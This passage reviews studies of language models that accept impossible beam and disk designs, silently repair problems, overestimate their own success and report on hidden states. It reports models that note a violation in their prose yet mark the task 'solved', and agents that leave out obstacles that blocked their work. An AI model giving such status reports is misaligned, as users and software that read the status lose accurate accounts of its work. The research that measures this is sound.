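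Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rejected every impossible design and no valid ones, even in an additional set where some violations were as small as 0.01%. Not every language model, therefore, has this gap.

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all accepted impossible beams more often than impossible disks, even though Yang and Wang had chosen beams because they expected the limit to be easier to calculate than for disks. The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. In the disk problems, the model has to find the boundary between the yielded and unyielded parts of the disk, and no such boundary exists past the burst speed. In the beam problems, the model can get three of the four answers without considering the stated load.

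### Asked only whether the design is feasible

For the direct comparison, Yang and Wang made 40 new beam problems and 40 new disk problems, half of them impossible. The text now said that all data were exact. In some calls, models gave full answers, with either one status for the whole problem or one for each quantity. In others, they answered a single question, such as whether the loads could reach the stated level "without plastic collapse of the beam".

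| Model and designs | Format of the full answer | Impossible designs accepted | Of these, rejected when asked only about feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, beams and disks | One status | 21 of 40 | 21 |
| Opus 5, beams and disks | Status for each quantity | 20 of 40 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, beams | One status | 6 of 20 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, beams | Status for each quantity | 5 of 20 | 5 |

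When asked only about feasibility, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and Gemini rejected all 20 of its impossible beams. Neither model rejected a valid design, even those only 0.03% below the limit. Both models must have calculated the limits accurately, because a habit of answering "no" to suspicious questions couldn't produce that result.

The feasibility question was also easier than the full problem because it specifically mentioned collapse or bursting. In the full problem, the model had to recognize on its own that a check was needed. A model can therefore answer the feasibility question correctly without routinely checking feasibility when unprompted.

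A third model, GPT-6-Luna, declined 10 to 13 of the 20 valid disks when asked for full answers, often because it found the calculation too difficult. It rejected none of them when asked only about feasibility. A model that says it cannot solve a problem may mean either that no answer exists or that it couldn't find one.

### Replies that contradict their own status

Some full answers include the judgement that the plan would fail, even though the reported status omits it. For one beam loaded 30% past the point of collapse, Opus 5 wrote that the stated load exceeded the collapse load, gave the moment at the collapse load instead, and reported "solved". Software that read only the status would have passed the design on.

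In the main set, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted a total of 74 impossible designs. Yang and Wang sorted these replies with a fixed set of text rules.

| What the reply contains | Replies |
|---|---|
| A statement of the violation, or a limit below the stated load or speed | 27 |
| Answers that fit a changed problem | 29 |
| Neither | 18 |

All 27 replies in the top row came from the two Opus models. The rule-based sorting is somewhat uncertain. GPT-6.1-Sol checked a sample without seeing the rules' labels and found a stated violation in all 38 replies that the rules had labeled as having one. But the limit it reported met the researchers' numerical test in only 32 of the 38, just below their target for agreement. No human checked the labels.

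Yang and Wang found the same behaviour across a wider range of problems in an earlier study, *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved* (2026). They tested 14 models on 30 pairs of problems, each with a valid version and one made impossible by a single change. In one pair, a beam rests on ground that can push it up but can't hold it down. The theory implies that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but in the impossible version a gauge there measured it moving down by 2.84 mm.

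The models failed on this example in different ways. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge and reported "solved". Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the reading without questioning it. Only Fable 5.1's reply is a report gap, although a program that read the status would get the same result from all three.

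Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 each answered 30 impossible problems, and 12 of their 90 replies did not reject the problem. All 12 stated the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected version of the problem. Eight of the 12 involved the beam on the ground, where it is natural to ignore a faulty gauge, so the pattern may be less common in other problems. Older models failed to reject more of the problems, and stated the flaw less often when they did so. Opus 4.8 failed to reject 23 problems and stated the flaw in only 8 of those replies. In 5 of those 8, it still gave figures for the impossible situation.

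OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports a related problem in agents. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests the models could often have reported the obstacle, though the instructions may also have made them look more carefully.

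### Why a model might still report "solved"

The answer format is one possible cause. When one status covers four quantities, a model that answers "cannot solve" has to discard three valid answers. Yang and Wang tested this by giving Opus 5 the same 20 impossible beams in three formats, all run at the same time. It rejected 3 under the ordinary instructions and 10 when told to decline if any quantity had no valid value. With a separate status for each quantity, it rejected 14. In all 14, it withheld only the impossible moment and got the other three answers right.

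That improvement didn't carry over to the new designs, where Opus 5 accepted about half of the impossible designs in either format. In a further test with a single status, it rejected 14 of 20 impossible beams when the impossible moment was the only question and 18 of 20 when the problem also asked for three valid quantities. This counts against the idea that the model accepted impossible beams to avoid losing valid answers, because it should then have rejected fewer when it had more valid answers to lose.

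In the earlier study, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12 and 9 respectively. However, Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the valid versions, down from 24. It hadn't mentioned the flaw in most of the impossible problems it had previously failed to reject, so the new format may have prompted it to check the problem as well as giving it a better label.

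Alternatively, the model may change the problem to make it solvable, then answer the changed version. The original beam problems didn't specify which strength to use where a thick section of the beam meets a thin one. Engineers use the strength of the weaker section, but using that of the stronger one makes 14 of the 20 impossible beams feasible. In one reply, Opus 5 used the stronger section and reported "solved", while adding that with the weaker one the beam would collapse first, "making part (4) unattainable".

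Yang and Wang then stated the rule in the text. Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20 beams, compared with none in a concurrent run of the original text. It used the weaker section for all 15 beams it accepted, but described the load as impossible in 13 of those replies. Clarifying the text stopped the repair but not most of the false reports. Repair can be useful if the model discloses what it changed. If a user asks whether "pick up B, stack B on C" works, a model might add the two steps that move A out of the way, but it should report that the original plan fails and offer the longer one. In the earlier study, 5 of the 11 repairs appeared only in the prose, not in the structured part of the reply that a program would read.

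Habits learned in training may also play a part. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of failure, guessing never costs anything. Yang and Wang told the models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9 and "cannot solve" would earn 0. For a model with probability p of being right, answering then has an expected score of

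p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9

which is positive only if p is above 0.9. Under these instructions, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks instead of 5, and Opus 5 all 18 instead of 9, with no valid disks rejected. But Haiku 5.5 also declined 16 of the 20 valid beams. This is only indirect evidence about training, because the experiment changed the prompt, which also drew attention to the option of declining.

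The last explanation is that the model doesn't judge whether a plan would work unless someone asks. This fits Gemini 3.8 Flash better than Opus 5. Gemini didn't give the collapse load in any of the 11 full answers in which it accepted one of the new impossible beams. But even calculating the load may not be enough to prompt the judgement. When another version of the problem required the collapse load, Gemini correctly gave 1.162 for a beam with a stated load of 1.511, then reported "solved". It apparently either didn't compare the two numbers or ignored the result.

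A missing judgement can't be the main reason Opus 5 accepts impossible designs. On the new designs, 10 of the 21 replies that accepted an impossible design under a single status stated the violation, and another 5 gave a limit below the stated load or speed. Access to Python didn't help either. In 22 of the 28 cases the model accepted, its own code printed a limit below the stated value. Opus 5 often seems to make the judgement but still choose a status that accepts the design, while Gemini may often fail before making the judgement.

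These rates may also change from week to week. In the earlier study, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs, then only 12 in a fourth with the same prompts, though it still solved almost as many valid problems. Anthropic may have changed the model between runs, or its behaviour may vary more than the first three runs showed.

### Problems that no arrangement can solve

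In the engineering problems, one number exceeds a limit. An unreachable goal in planning is usually harder to spot because it depends on how several conditions interact. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) studied one such case, matching the members of two groups according to their preferences, in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*.

Suppose two applicants are each indifferent between two employers, and both employers are indifferent between the applicants. A strict rule called super stability forbids any arrangement in which an applicant and an employer who aren't matched with each other would both be at least as happy together as with their current matches. Because everyone is indifferent, every way of pairing them leaves such an applicant and employer, so no arrangement satisfies the rule.

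Hosseini and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b on possible and impossible versions of such problems. GPT-5.2 recognised impossible cases well with 10 participants, where it could try nearly all arrangements. With 30, it did no better than the other models. When the prompt allowed the models to report that no solution existed, they detected more of the impossible cases but also wrongly declared more of the possible ones impossible. A higher rejection rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at telling possible problems from impossible ones.

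The models did no better at recognising impossibility when they only had to choose from a list of candidate solutions. They rarely picked "none of the above" when it was correct, and nearly all of their wrong choices satisfied a weaker version of the rule. As with the repairs in the engineering studies, the models answered an easier question than the one the user asked.

Hosseini and colleagues also found that the models made unstated assumptions when a question had no determined answer. The models were given a person's ranking of single items and had to say which of two bundles that person would prefer. When the ranking didn't determine the answer, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, usually without saying that this was an assumption. Letting them write programs made no difference, because they built the same assumption into the code.

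### Forecasts of their own success

Models can also estimate their chance of succeeding at a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 programming tasks. Most models' estimates still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

The two results are compatible because a model can rank tasks correctly and still be overconfident. If a model forecasts a 90% chance of success on every task it goes on to solve and 80% on every task it fails, its AUROC is a perfect 1. But if it solves half of the tasks, its average forecast is 85% and its actual success rate is 50%, so it would still attempt too many of them.

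Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts of their own success, but those forecasts were too high. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, accepting only about half the contracts and starting to make a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before.

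On longer programming tasks, the researchers asked the models for a new forecast after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they would fail. These models are now a year or more old, but *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found a similar problem in agents judging work they had finished. One agent, based on a Gemini model, predicted success in 77% of cases and succeeded in 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs tended to give the most accurate forecasts, which again suggests that a model may not check its work until it is asked to.

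A model may respond rationally to a forecast, but that doesn't show that the forecast reflects what the model can do. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" near the end of a model's reasoning. The model then either answered or asked a tool for help. Across nine open models and two sets of questions, the median rate of asking for help was 20.6 percentage points higher with the doubtful sentence than with the confident one. A median of only 42% of the changed decisions were right, 2 percentage points more than if the researchers had changed decisions at random. The models followed the sentence almost regardless of whether they could answer the question. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, a model's decision might likewise match its forecast partly because the model had just written the forecast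 down.

Training can make these forecasts more informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B that learned to state its confidence at each step, with a score that depended on how the whole run ended. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Most of the gain came from the agent recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It was still hard to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, as it was with the probes on agents' hidden states. The agent's stated confidence is therefore a better guide to its chance of success at a task than to whether its current plan is working.

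### Reports about hidden states themselves

None of these answers has to be a report on the model's internal state. When Opus 5 says a beam would collapse, it may be calculating the limit from scratch. A forecast can be based on how difficult a task looks. To test whether a model can report on its own hidden states, researchers need a question that the model can't answer from the text alone.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences. They added a large vector to the hidden states of one sentence and asked the model to identify that sentence, which it could not do from the text alone. They also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the hidden state at the last token.

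| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe could easily decode the information long before the model could report it. In this case at least, further training closed that gap, while the probe's score hardly changed.

The size of the gap also depended heavily on where the researchers added the vector. The 89.6% comes from adding it at the model's first layer, which they chose because it gave the best answers. When they added it a few layers later, the released model answered correctly only 37.7% of the time. Testing at only one layer can therefore make a model look either unable to report its internal state or very good at it.

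Even the high score shows only a narrow ability. The probe did better than chance on a network with random weights (37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels), so the added vector leaves a trace even in an untrained network. The model may have learned to detect that trace without learning to report anything else about its computation.

The equivalent test for plans would change only the hidden states of an open model. Researchers could give the model the text of a puzzle in which A stands beside B, edit the hidden states to encode A as on top of B, and ask whether the hand can pick up B. An answer of "no" would show that the edit had influenced the answer, if random edits of the same size didn't have the same effect. Researchers could then repeat the edit and request a full plan with a status. If the model answered "no" to the direct question but still reported a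 plan beginning "pick up B" as a success, they would have found a report gap and would know which internal information the report omitted.
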